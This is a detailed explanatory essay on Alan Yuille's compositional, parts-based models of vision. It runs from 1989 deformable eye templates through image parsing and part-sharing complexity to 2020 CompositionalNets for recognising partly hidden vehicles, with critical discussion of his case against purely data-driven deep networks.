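# Alan Yuille's compositional models and the case for them as a route to robust vision

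## Why Yuille argues that large datasets are not enough

Alan Yuille (born 1955) is an English researcher in computer vision, the field that builds systems that extract information from images. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Cambridge in 1981, turned to vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard, and joined Johns Hopkins University as a professor in 2016. For decades he has argued that a vision system should represent objects and scenes as structures built from reusable parts.

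In the opinion paper *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Chenxi Liu (2018) credit deep networks with enormous successes but argue that no dataset will be large enough for the hardest visual tasks. The paper went through several versions up to 2020. In the first, from May 2018, they warned that such methods "may run into fundamental difficulties" with the complexity of natural images. By January 2019 they thought it "highly unlikely" that deep networks "in their current forms" could cope, and in the final journal version they still limit the claim to current networks.

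### Learning from examples and building from parts

A deep network is a neural network with many layers of simple computing units, joined by numerical weights. To train one to name objects, researchers collect images that people have labelled, feed them through the network, and gradually adjust the weights so that its answers match the labels more often. They then test it on labelled images they held back, usually from the same collection, and report the share it names correctly. Training and testing both treat the dataset as a random sample from one distribution of images. If the sample is large and representative, a good score on the held-back images predicts a good score on further images of the same kind, but it predicts much less about images of other kinds.

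For each location in the image, a layer of the network computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the pattern there. Yuille and Liu roughly describe these vectors as a dictionary of templates. Lower layers match small local patterns, higher layers match larger ones, and the last layers choose a label from the matches. Such a network can store an enormous variety of patterns, but on this view it "cannot extrapolate much beyond the patterns" in its training set.

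A compositional model explicitly represents an object or scene as parts, which are made of smaller parts, and rules for how the parts may be arranged. Researchers often call these rules a grammar. *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation*, from the AI company Vicarious, gives the example of a coffee pot, whose representation should stay much the same whether the pot stands alone on a countertop or sits inside a larger appliance.

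Many compositional models are also generative models, which assign a probability to an image, or to its feature vectors, given what is in the scene. A program can use such a model to interpret an image by finding the scene description that would best reproduce it, a method the mathematician Ulf Grenander called analysis by synthesis. For an image I, the program looks for the description S that maximises P(I | S) × P(S), where P(S) is the probability of that scene before the image is seen. Yuille and Liu illustrate this with pictures of overlapping letters. A program that matches whole letter shapes finds a poor match wherever one letter covers another, but a generative model can attribute the missing strokes to the letter on top, a step known as explaining away.

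### The argument from combinations

Yuille and Liu start from the variety of possible images. Choosing objects from a fixed stock and placing them in different positions can produce exponentially many scenes. Even a single object can be partly hidden in exponentially many ways, and it can appear against any background. They call this a combinatorial explosion.

To estimate how many images are possible, they imagine a graphics program that draws one object from 13 parameters. Yuille lists these in *Deep Nets*, a talk from around 2019 with the same title as the paper: four for the camera, four for the lighting, one each for texture and material, and three for the layout of the scene. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000^13 = 10^39 different images. A person who saw 30 images a second around the clock would see about 10^9 in a year, and would need 10^30 years to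 see them all.

Datasets are finite, so they can only contain a tiny fraction of these images. Yuille and Liu think this is not a problem for some tasks. For instance, the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum, so a set of medical scans can cover most of what a network will encounter. They are concerned about less constrained problems, especially video of people interacting with the world.

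Images missing from a dataset matter because, Yuille and Liu think, current deep networks interpolate between training images but extrapolate poorly beyond them. A vision system therefore needs parts and rules that it can learn from a finite number of images and then recombine to interpret images unlike any of them. Their evidence that this is possible is human vision, since people see nowhere near 10^39 images and can still learn from a few examples. They also call for causal models of the three-dimensional world and of how it produces images. They liken such models to Newton's laws, which have few free parameters, and contrast them with Ptolemaic astronomy, which predicted accurately but needed a great deal of data to fix its epicycles.

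### Failures from 2016 to 2019

The evidence for poor extrapolation came largely from tests in which researchers altered a scene in ways that would not confuse a person. In 2016 Weichao Qiu and Yuille used UnrealCV, a tool for controlling virtual scenes, to show the object detector Faster R-CNN a sofa from different angles. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when it finds the sofa and falls when it raises false alarms, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. Yuille and Liu suggest that the training images were biased towards particular views.

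In 2018 Jianyu Wang, Yuille and others pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. A deep network then labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars. Amir Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar behaviour that year when they added an elephant to a picture of a living room. In one result described in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the network relabelled a chair as a couch, no longer detected a nearby cup, and identified the elephant as a chair.

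Yuille also reports that his group showed two action-recognition networks computer-generated clips of a single boxer punching. One network, TSN, never gave the right label as its top answer. The other, I3D, ranked each of its two punching labels first in 6.25 per cent of cases. Networks trained on real footage often do worse on synthetic footage, but the drop is usually smaller. When the researchers mapped which image regions led to the labels on real punching videos, the maps highlighted the ropes of the boxing ring.

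These results show that networks of the time could score high on a benchmark and still have major weaknesses. They don't show whether more varied training data would fix those weaknesses, and networks trained on far larger datasets have since become much more robust.

### The counting objection

The figure of 10^39 is a count of images, and a learner may need far fewer examples. If each of the 13 parameters contributed separately to what the system has to predict, 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values would describe the whole space. If the parameters interacted only in pairs, there would be 78 pairs with a million combinations each, or 78 million values, which is a realistic size for an image collection. The full 10^39 matters only if the effect of each parameter depends unpredictably on all the others.

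Learning theory points the same way. Yuille and Liu appeal to theorems on "probably approximately correct" learning, whose lesson they summarise as a need for much more training data than there are hypotheses for the learner to consider. The standard bound for a finite set of hypotheses is milder. Take a learner that chooses among |H| hypotheses and finds one that fits all its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new images from the same distribution will be at most ε, provided that the number of examples m satisfies

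m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

This formula does not include the number of possible images. That number matters only if the learner considers every possible way of labelling them. With two labels and N images there are 2^N labellings, so ln |H| is about 0.69 N, and the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of images. A learner that considers only labellings with some regular structure needs far fewer examples. Yuille's worry still applies, however, because the guarantee does not cover images from a different distribution, and a learner with a low average error can still fail completely on rare cases.

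Structure is indispensable, as Yuille holds, but a deep network might find it without an engineer's help. Each layer of a network computes a function of the layer below, and some tasks can be broken into steps in the same way. For example, a task might combine eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one output remains, which takes seven two-input functions. If every input and intermediate result can take 1,000 values, a single table for the whole task would need 10^24 entries, while separate tables for the seven functions would need 7 million in total. Some theorists of deep learning argue that recognising objects in clutter is a hierarchical task of this kind, which would help to explain why deep networks do well at it.

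Yuille and Liu's own paper contains evidence for the same view. They cite a 2015 finding that networks trained to classify scenes develop units that respond to particular objects, while networks trained on objects develop units that respond to parts. Also in 2015, Wang, Yuille and others found recurring patterns of feature vectors that corresponded roughly to the parts of vehicles, although the networks had been given no information about parts.

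In his talk Yuille concedes that deep networks "may be able to deal with" the 13-parameter case, though they would need many examples and might do worse than a system that separated geometry, texture and lighting. He puts more weight on scenes with several objects and on occlusion, where something in front of an object hides part of it. If one of M patches covers an object at one of N positions, there are only M × N cases. But if every position can hold any of the patches or none, there are (M + 1)^N cases, or about 7 × 10^20 for 10 patches and 20 positions. The objection still applies, because a system that judged each position separately would have only 200 pairings of patch and position to learn. Yuille needs to show that explicit parts make this separation easier or more reliable than training alone does, and his group's later experiments on partly hidden objects are relevant to that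 question.

He also disputes that a hierarchy of functions is the right kind of structure. In The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter 2019 version of the paper, he and Liu accept that deep networks compose high-level features from lower-level ones, but say that this is not what they mean by compositional. In the talk, he calls this "functional composition" and says that deep networks lack "semantic composition", an explicit representation of parts and subparts. Their internal parts are implicit and often hard to interpret, whereas a model with explicit parts can switch off the regions that something else covers.

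This distinction is easy to apply to a model's design and much harder to apply to what a network has learned. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal definition because, they argued, no mathematical and measurable one existed. Without an agreed measure, the claim that "deep networks are not compositional in our sense" is difficult to test except through behaviour. Research on language has the same problem. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) revisits the 1988 objection of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who doubted neural networks as models of cognition because constituent structure is not built into them. It then considers whether modern networks have overcome this limitation or merely imitate compositional behaviour with imperfect heuristics.

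### Reading distorted letters

Yuille and Liu report that deep networks did much worse than an explicitly compositional model at reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites have used to tell people from programs. Dileep George and colleagues published the model, which is generative, in 2017. It represented each letter as a composition of elementary pieces and kept the letter's geometry separate from its appearance. Part detectors first proposed letters from the bottom up. A top-down stage then accepted or rejected each proposal, accounting for strokes that another letter had covered and imposing a consistent reading on the whole string. Yuille and Liu presume that the deep networks did worse because they could not capture the process that generates the images.

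This is real evidence for the approach, but CAPTCHAs suit it unusually well. Yuille and Liu think researchers can already write good generative models for only a few things, including letters, faces and regular textures. CAPTCHAs also come from a small grammar of characters, fonts and overlaps, while nobody has written a grammar for city streets. They acknowledge that learning the building blocks and the rules is hard, that even the nature of the rules is debatable, and that compositional models had been less successful than deep networks on the standard benchmarks. In later slides, Yuille suggests avoiding part of the difficulty by building the generative model on a deep network's features, which is easier than building it on images.

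### Testing for the worst case

A finite dataset is as much of a problem for testing as for training. Yuille and Liu note that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road. Suppose one street image in 100,000 shows a baby in the road, and a system fails to detect the baby every time. A random test set of 50,000 images has only about a 39 per cent chance of including such an image, and the failure lowers the system's expected accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point.

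Yuille and Liu would rather look for failures deliberately, as engineers do with aircraft. Yuille's slogan is "Let your worst enemy test your algorithm". For some tasks, researchers already know the main hazards. Stereo vision, which estimates depth from two views, has trouble with shiny surfaces and regions without texture. In 2018 Yuille's group used computer graphics to vary such hazards systematically and see which algorithms withstood them. Most visual tasks have no short list of hazards, so for these they would extend the adversarial attack, a change to an image that someone designs to make a network err. Their version would alter the scene, by hiding part of an object or changing its material, rather than making imperceptible changes to pixels as the usual attack does. These alterations would stay within limits that leave human perception largely unaffected.

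Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a procedure in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*. Their examiner chooses each test case based on a system's results so far, so different systems face different tests. It searches a space of permitted cases for the worst error it can find, whereas a conventional benchmark estimates a system's average error over a distribution of images. According to slides for a talk on the method, the motive was that machines had overtaken people in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet Shu and colleagues knew of nobody who believed that machines were superior. They suspected that the evaluation protocol was at fault.

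The search for weaknesses also faces the combinatorial explosion. It can reveal a weakness, but failing to find one in a tiny part of 10^39 images is weak evidence of safety. Yuille and Liu expect compositional models to help, because an engineer can use their explicit structure to work out where they are likely to fail. They also think such models should be harder to fool than deep networks. This is a prediction about future systems. They say that anyone can mount adversarial attacks against any vision algorithm, and that most of the alternatives to deep networks would have been much easier to attack.

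## Yuille's models of objects as assemblies of parts before deep learning

Yuille began building models with explicit parts in the late 1980s, more than 20 years before deep networks took over computer vision. He drew on pattern theory, Grenander's programme for describing the regularities in images and other signals with probability models. The mathematicians David Mumford and Stuart Geman also shaped his approach. Mumford proposed that the brain interprets images by passing information both up and down a hierarchy, and Geman and colleagues developed a mathematics of objects built recursively from parts. Yuille and Liu quote Geman's remark that "the world is compositional or God exists". Geman meant that if people could not build up their knowledge from simpler pieces, God would have had to wire it in by hand.

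### Deformable templates

Eyes vary in size, shape and position from one photograph to the next, so a fixed picture of an eye matches few of them. Yuille, Cohen and Hallinan (1989), in *Feature Extraction from Faces Using Deformable Templates*, replaced the fixed picture with a few adjustable curves. A circle represents the iris and two parabolas represent the eyelids. Eleven numbers control the drawing:

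- the centre of the eye and the centre of the iris (two coordinates each)
- the radius of the iris, r
- the half-width of the eye, b, and the heights of the upper and lower lids, a and c
- the angle of the eye
- the positions of two points in the white of the eye, one on each side of the iris

The input is an image of a face and a rough starting position. The program first computes maps of the image's valleys (dark spots), peaks (bright spots) and edges (abrupt changes in brightness). It then adjusts the 11 numbers to minimise an energy, a score that is low when the template fits well. The energy is a sum of these terms, in which c1 to c6 are weights:

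- **Valleys:** −c1 × the average valley strength inside the iris.
- **Edges:** −c2 × the average edge strength around the iris, − c3 × the average edge strength along the lids.
- **Brightness:** c4 × the average brightness of the iris, − c5 × the average brightness of the white.
- **Peaks:** −c6 × the peak strength at the two points in the white.
- **Prior shape:** a penalty for unusual proportions, made up of squared differences such as (b − 2r)².

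The prior penalty is lowest when the iris is in the centre of the eye, b is twice r, a is half of b, and c is half of a. For an iris with a radius of 10 pixels, the eye with the lowest penalty extends 20 pixels to each side from its centre, 10 up and 5 down. The template can depart from these proportions if the image evidence outweighs the penalty.

To find the minimum, the program repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. It begins with only the valley term, which moves the circle onto the dark iris, along with the rest of the template. It then adds the edge and brightness terms for the iris. Once the circle fits, an "inertia" term holds it nearly still while the program fits the angle and the lids. The output is the final set of 11 numbers. In the journal version, Yuille, Hallinan and Cohen (1992) used such numbers to describe and track eyes and mouths.

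Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, relate energies of this kind to probabilities. If the probability of an interpretation is proportional to exp(−E), the interpretation with the lowest energy E is also the most probable. The image terms then correspond to P(I | S) and the prior term to P(S). This correspondence is only loose for the eye template, because its image terms score a few features and could not generate a picture of a face.

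The method depended heavily on its starting position, which a person originally had to supply. From a bad start, the program could stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a much better fit exists elsewhere. Tan and Zhang describe this as the template's usual problem in *An energy minimization process for extracting eye feature based on deformable template*. An engineer also had to design a new template for each kind of feature, and the template ignored the rest of the image, so the program could not check whether something other than an eye would better explain a dark spot.

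### Image parsing

In *Image Parsing*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2003) set out to explain every pixel in an image. Their program takes a photograph, such as a street scene, and produces a "parsing graph", which divides the scene into patterns much as a grammatical diagram divides a sentence. The graph can in principle have many levels, but the version that Tu and colleagues (2005) tested had the whole scene at the top, a variable number of patterns below it, and the pixels at the bottom. Each pixel belonged to exactly one pattern.

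The program modeled 66 types of pattern: three generic ones (constant brightness, texture and smooth shading), faces, and 62 letters and digits. The letters and digits were deformable templates, which could stretch, rotate, shear and bend. Each type had a generative model that gave the probability of the pixels in its region. The program used analysis by synthesis to search for the most probable description W of the image I, where p(I | W) was the product of the probabilities of all the regions.

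There are too many possible descriptions to try them all, so the program makes a long series of random changes to one description. A change can add or delete a face or a character, split or merge regions, switch a region to another type, or shift a boundary. The program uses fast bottom-up detectors to choose where to propose changes, and the generative models to accept or reject them.

Suppose the current description W contains three generic regions and a letter T. The detectors have found three more candidate characters, an E, an X and another T, and have weighted each by its resemblance to the stored template. The program picks one at random in proportion to these weights. If it picks the E, it forms a new description W′ that includes the E, and accepts it with probability

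α = min{1, [p(W′ | I) × Q(W | W′)] / [p(W | I) × Q(W′ | W)]}.

Here Q(W′ | W) is the probability of proposing this change and Q(W | W′) is the probability of proposing the reverse. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.5. If the E makes the description 12 times as probable, the ratio is 12 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 10, so the program accepts the change. If the "E" is really a patch of leaves that the texture model fits much better, W′ might be only 0.012 times as probable as W. The ratio is then 0.01, and the program accepts the change once in 100 tries. Occasionally accepting a less probable description lets the program escape local minima.

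The detectors needed this check, as the face detector's results on 162 images show. When it was set to miss only one face, it raised 7,542 false alarms. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 65 but missed 26 faces. In Tu and colleagues' street scenes, the full parser removed false alarms in foliage and shadow because the generic region models fit those pixels better. It also recovered a digit 9 that the text detector had missed at every setting, and it treated a woman's dark glasses as a separate shaded region so that the face model did not have to fit them. These are individual examples, and Tu and colleagues report no error rates for the full parser. The parser typically took 10 to 40 minutes per image on a Pentium 4 computer.

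The parser still handled each face or character as a single unit. To add another kind of object, an engineer had to supply another detector and another generative model, even if the object had much in common with existing ones.

### Learning a dictionary of parts

Long Zhu, Yuanhao Chen, Yuille and others next built models with several levels of parts. One form was the AND/OR graph, which they applied to horses in 2007. An AND node stands for something that needs all of its parts, such as a head, a torso and legs, in a suitable arrangement. An OR node offers a choice between versions of a part, such as a straight leg or a bent one. An AND node with four parts, each with three versions, stores 12 versions but covers 3^4 = 81 combinations. The program uses the same model to find an object and its boundary in an image and to locate its parts.

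*Part and appearance sharing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2010) uses a family of recursive compositional models to detect several kinds of object from several viewpoints. Each model is a probability distribution over a hierarchy of parts, and different models can share the same parts. The output includes the object's identity, the viewpoint and the positions of the subparts.

In 2008 the group also described a method for learning the parts from images that contained the object but had no labels marking its position or outline. The program starts with short edges and looks for groups that appear in the same arrangement more often than chance would predict, which the researchers called a "suspicious coincidence". For instance, if two kinds of edge are independent and each appears in 10 per cent of places, they should appear together in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 5 per cent, they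 may belong to the same part. When several candidate parts explain the same piece of the image, the program keeps the best one, a rule called "competitive exclusion". The surviving parts form a dictionary, and the program combines them into larger parts in the same way until it finds no more. A top-down stage then checks the resulting model and fills in missing pieces.

This removed much of the hand design, but the dictionaries described shapes made of edges, not the full appearance of objects. The work also did not establish how much computation a shared dictionary would save as the number of objects grew.

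### How much part sharing saves

Yuille and Mottaghi (2013), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, answered that question for a version of these models. They begin with the letters T and L, which both consist of a horizontal and a vertical bar:

T = (horizontal, vertical, λ_T) and L = (horizontal, vertical, λ_L).

The two letters differ only in λ, the average displacement between the bars and how much it can vary. A program looking for both letters therefore needs to search for each bar only once. Letters can also be parts of larger shapes. In general, each part at level h consists of r parts from level h − 1, and a dictionary M_h lists the different parts at that level. The dictionary at the top level, H, lists the objects.

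The model records a letter's position more coarsely than the positions of its bars, which already supply the detail. The letter's position is the average of its bars' positions, rounded to a point on a coarser grid. If the image has |D₀| positions, the grid at level h has q^h × |D₀|, where q is a fraction such as 1/4. Yuille and Mottaghi call this coarsening the executive-summary principle, since an executive may want to know that there is a horse in the field but not where its legs are. They relate it to a hypothesis by Tai Sing Lee and Mumford that the lower visual areas of the brain act as a high-resolution buffer.

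The program interprets an image in two passes. In the bottom-up pass, it first scores each elementary feature at each position by the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the local image if the feature is there, divided by its probability if there is only background. It then scores every larger part τ at every position x on that part's grid:

φ(x, τ) = max [φ(x₁, τ₁) + … + φ(x_r, τ_r) + log P(x₁, …, x_r | x, τ)].

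The maximum is over the possible positions of the subparts, and the last term penalises unlikely arrangements. At the top level, the program reports every object whose score exceeds a threshold. The top-down pass starts from these objects and retrieves the subpart positions that gave the best score, level by level, down to the elementary features. For example, the program detects a cow on the right of the image before it locates the cow's feet. Context from the whole object also rules out false matches at lower levels.

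Most of the cost comes from the bottom-up pass. Let C be the number of subpart arrangements that the program tries for each part at each position. A single object has r^(H−h) parts at level h, so searching for all the objects separately costs

|M_H| × |D₀| × C × Σ q^h r^(H−h),

where the sum runs from h = 1 to H. With sharing, the program searches for each dictionary entry once, and the cost is

|D₀| × C × Σ |M_h| q^h.

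For example, let q = 1/4, r = 2 and H = 5, with 4^h parts at level h. The table gives the amount of computation at each level in units of |D₀| × C, the image size times the number of part configurations.

| Level | Parts in dictionary | Fraction of image positions | Cost with sharing | Cost without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 512 |
| 3 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 | 64 |
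| 4 | 256 | 1/256 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 4,681 |

Sharing reduces the computation needed to search for 1,024 objects by a factor of more than 900. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the lowest levels, where separate searches would look for the same four parts thousands of times. A sixth level would raise the number of objects to 4,096 and the computation to 6 units with sharing, compared with 37,449 without it.

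### Three ways the dictionary can grow

The example belongs to the first of three regimes that Yuille and Mottaghi analyse, in which the dictionary grows exponentially, as (1/q)^h. The number of parts then rises exactly as fast as the number of positions falls, so every level needs the same amount of computation. The total computation for the search is therefore linear in the number of levels, although the number of objects is exponential. The paper gives the number of objects as "order q^H", but q is less than 1, and the paper's own assumption gives (1/q)^H.

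This regime requires that most combinations of parts never occur. If every pair of parts formed a new part, the dictionary in the example would grow from 4 to 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion, and the computation needed, even with shared parts, would also grow enormously. The coarse grids also limit the number of levels. With q = 1/4, an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has only one position left after ten levels, when the dictionary contains about a million objects. That is still far more than the roughly 30,000 objects estimated by the psychologist Irving Biederman, whom Yuille and Mottaghi cite.

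For the second regime, Yuille and Mottaghi used the dictionaries that Zhu and colleagues had learned from images. These grew rapidly at the lower levels and shrank at the higher ones, and the resulting amount of computation roughly agreed with the exponential model. They conclude that sharing helps if the dictionary grows more slowly than (1/q)^h and has fewer than r^(H−h) parts at level h. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because r^(H−h) is the number of level-h parts in one object. With |M_H| objects, sharing reduces computation at any level that has fewer than |M_H| × r^(H−h) different parts.

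In the third regime the dictionary shrinks exponentially, with r^(H−h) parts at level h. Yuille and Mottaghi suggest that this could happen if the parts describe appearance, because many local patterns of brightness can be summarised at higher levels as "cat-fur" or just "fur". Sharing then doesn't reduce the computation on a serial computer, which carries out one operation at a time. With the values of q, r and H used above, the dictionary would have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 parts, and the search would take about 4.57 units with or without sharing. The formula, taken literally, leaves one object whose parts are all different, so there is nothing to share.

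Parallel hardware can save time in all three regimes. With a separate processing unit for every part at every position on its grid, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of levels. However, the number of units grows exponentially in the third regime. Yuille and Mottaghi speculate that this could explain why the first visual areas of the brain are so large, though they call the idea "extremely conjectural".

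### What remained difficult

All these results concern how much computation inference takes once a model exists. They do not show that a compositional model can learn from few examples or that it will be robust to unfamiliar images. The longer version by Yuille and Mottaghi (2015) summarises the earlier learning method and adds a separate analysis of robustness, but still does not "directly address learning". The analysis of computation also assumes that objects do not overlap, so it leaves out occlusion.

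Deep networks also compute each feature once and use it for many labels, so the saving doesn't give explicit parts a clear advantage over them. Yuille and Mottaghi expected similar results to hold for related hierarchical models, and Yuille and Kersten count shared features among the reasons for the success of AlexNet, the network that won over much of the field in 2012. Explicit parts do make the analysis easier and let a program report where the parts are.

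Yuille and Liu concede that parts and grammars are hard to learn, and call the dictionaries learned from edges only a "limited success". Researchers also lacked realistic generative models for most things other than letters, faces and regular textures. Yuille and Kersten write that such models are only now becoming practical for object recognition, thanks to computer graphics and diffusion models (networks that generate realistic images). Even after large labelled datasets became available, researchers didn't have the tools to learn the probabilities that a generative model needs, so they trained deep networks to go directly from the image to the answer.

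## Adding a parts model to a deep network to recognise partly hidden objects

Unlike the earlier models from Yuille's group, deep networks provided features that cope with small deformations and changes in lighting and texture. Between 2015 and 2020, the group built a compositional model from the part-like patterns they had found inside trained networks, and tested it on partly hidden vehicles.

### Part detectors inside a trained network

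Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, started with VGG-16, a deep network trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. They ran it on cropped pictures of one type of vehicle at a time, took the feature vectors from an intermediate layer, and scaled each vector to length 1. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to group vectors that pointed in similar directions, and called each cluster a "visual concept". Merging similar clusters left between 176 (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes). The image patches corresponding to a typical cluster all showed the same thing, such as a wheel or a window.

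To measure this, the researchers had people mark the parts in about 10,000 vehicle images, including 35 kinds of car part. They used each visual concept as a detector, which detects a part wherever the feature vector is close enough to the cluster's centre. For car parts, the best visual concepts had a mean average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best single filters (individual numbers in the feature vector). On a smaller set of car landmarks, the visual concepts scored 0.45, while detectors trained on labelled landmarks scored 0.58.

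The clusters don't correspond neatly to parts. Several clusters may cover different regions of one part, and one cluster may respond to both side windows and front windows. Some respond to the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. The clusters also don't encode how the parts of a vehicle should be arranged, or what to do when some are missing.

### A first model with yes-or-no parts

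Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) added a parts model to a deep network in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*. Their model has a dictionary of 600 parts, 50 for each of 12 object classes. At each position in the image, it records whether each part is present and compares the results with the probability of finding each part there for each class. Wheels appear in different places when a car is seen from the side and from the front, so every class has four sets of probabilities for different views. The model can also treat any position as occluded and ignore the parts expected there.

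When pasted objects hid 60–80 per cent of a vehicle, the model classified 87.1 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 42.7 per cent for VGG-16. On fully visible vehicles the model was less accurate than VGG-16, at 92.1 per cent against 98.6 per cent. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore used the model only when the network's confidence fell below 0.6. This combination was 98.3 per cent accurate on fully visible vehicles and 87.2 per cent accurate on the heavily hidden ones.

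In *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (2019), the same group found that the model was poor at identifying which regions were occluded, partly because rounding each match to yes or no discards useful information. The rounding also prevented them from training the whole system at once, since that requires small changes in the parts to produce small changes in the score.

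### How a CompositionalNet classifies an image

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues solved both problems by replacing the last layers of VGG-16, which normally turn features into a label, with a generative model of the features. They called the result a CompositionalNet.

The remaining layers of VGG-16 convert the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with a feature vector f_p at each position p. Each vector has length 1, so only its direction matters.

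**Comparison with parts.** The program compares f_p with the centre μ_k of every part cluster k. It uses a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions:

p(f_p | k) = exp(σ × μ_k · f_p) / Z(σ).

The product μ_k · f_p is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, σ controls how quickly the probability falls as the angle grows, and Z(σ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kortylewski and colleagues set σ to 30. A vector whose cosine with the centre is 0.9 is then about 20 times less probable than a perfect match, and one with a cosine of 0.5 is about 3 million times less probable.

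**Expected positions.** For each class and viewpoint, the model has a map of where each part is likely to be. The map consists of weights α_{p,k}, which add up to 1 at each position. For a car seen from the side, the wheel clusters would have large weights near the bottom left and bottom right. The probability of the feature vector at position p is

E_p = Σ_k α_{p,k} × p(f_p | k).

There are four maps per class. The program finds the viewpoints itself by grouping training images with similar patterns of parts.

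At every position, the program compares the object model with five occluder models. It learns the occluder models from images that contain none of the target objects. Some mostly fit plain surfaces, and others fit textured ones. An occluder can be anywhere, so each occluder model uses the same weights at all positions. O_p is the probability of the feature vector under the best of the five. If O_p is higher than E_p, the probability under the object model, the program treats the position as occluded. This is a form of explaining away, as in image parsing, except that the program doesn't need to identify the object in front.

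At each position, the program takes the higher of E_p and O_p, then combines these values into a score for each viewpoint. Each class's score is its highest viewpoint score, and the program chooses the class with the highest score. The positions where the occluder's value, O_p, is higher form a map of the hidden regions.

Without the occluder term, one hidden part can ruin the correct class's score. In this invented example, something covers the object at position 4, and the occluder model assigns a probability of 0.2 at every position.

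| Position | True class | Rival class | True class with occluder | Rival class with occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.0021 | 0.0068 | 0.042 | 0.0068 |

Without the occluder model, the rival class scores higher than the true class, even though it fits worse at three of the four positions. Adding the occluder model puts the true class well ahead. The rival's score doesn't improve, because its fit never falls below 0.2.

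The example multiplies the probabilities, as the paper's definition of the model does, but the paper gives the network's score as a sum, Σ_p max(E_p, O_p). The two are equivalent if E_p and O_p are logarithms of probabilities, but the paper defines them as the probabilities themselves. Adding the numbers in the table gives the true class the higher score, 1.81 to 1.15, even without an occluder model, because a single bad position can no longer cancel the good ones. Some of the network's robustness could therefore come from adding rather than multiplying.

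### Training the parts

The program starts from clusters like those of 2015 and then adjusts the network, the part clusters and the maps together. It minimises a loss with four terms:

L = L_class + 0.1 × L_weight + 5 × L_vmf + 1 × L_mix.

- **L_class** is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- **L_weight** discourages large weights in the VGG-16 layers.
- **L_vmf** is −Σ_p max_k log p(f_p | k), which pulls each cluster centre towards the feature vectors nearest to it.
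- **L_mix** is −Σ log E_p over the positions that the program considers visible. It makes the maps match where parts really occur, and leaves out regions that seem to be occluded.

The last two terms keep the model generative. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in the longer journal version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their importance with a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt, a newer network than VGG-16. It averaged 94.1 per cent on artificially occluded vehicles with both terms and 84.4 per cent without them, while an ordinary ResNeXt averaged 83.4 per cent. The untrained starting point, with clusters and maps taken directly from the data, reached 87.0 per cent. So including parts, maps and occluders in the model was not enough, because training it only to get the labels right removed most of its advantage over the ordinary ResNeXt.

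### Results on vehicles

The 2020 tests used images cropped around vehicles. One set had artificial occluders, either boxes (white, noisy or textured) or cut-out pictures of other objects. Another used photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with real objects in front of the vehicles. The table compares VGG-16 with the best CompositionalNet, which combined parts from two layers.

| Test | VGG-16 | CompositionalNet |
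|---|---|---|
| Artificial occluders, mean of all conditions | 83.6% | 95.4% |
| 60–80% of the vehicle behind cut-out objects | 62.2% | 88.4% |
| Real occluders, after training on unoccluded COCO images | 82.4% | 93.0% |
| Real occluders, after training with pasted occluders as well | 90.6% | 94.4% |

These were large gains for 2020, and they came without any loss of accuracy on fully visible vehicles, where both systems scored about 99 per cent. Kortylewski and colleagues also located the occluders more accurately than with the yes-or-no model, although the training labels only named the vehicle.

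Training both systems on images with pasted occluders cut the advantage on real occlusion from 10.6 percentage points to 3.8. Yuille argues that no dataset can contain every kind of occlusion, but a modest variety of pasted boxes and objects was enough to prepare VGG-16 for many real occluders it had never seen.

The averages for real occlusion also weight four levels of difficulty equally, although the easiest level had 2,036 images and the hardest, with 60–80 per cent of the vehicle hidden, had only 73. After training with pasted occluders, the CompositionalNet got 66 of those 73 right and VGG-16 got 59. If every image counted equally, the averages of 82.4 and 93.0 per cent in the third row would become about 94 and 97 per cent.

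VGG-16 was six years old by 2020, and its score depended heavily on how the researchers trained it. The 2020 paper repeats the 2019 results for the yes-or-no model, but its VGG-16 score on the vehicles most hidden by cut-out objects is 62.2 per cent, up from 42.7 per cent.

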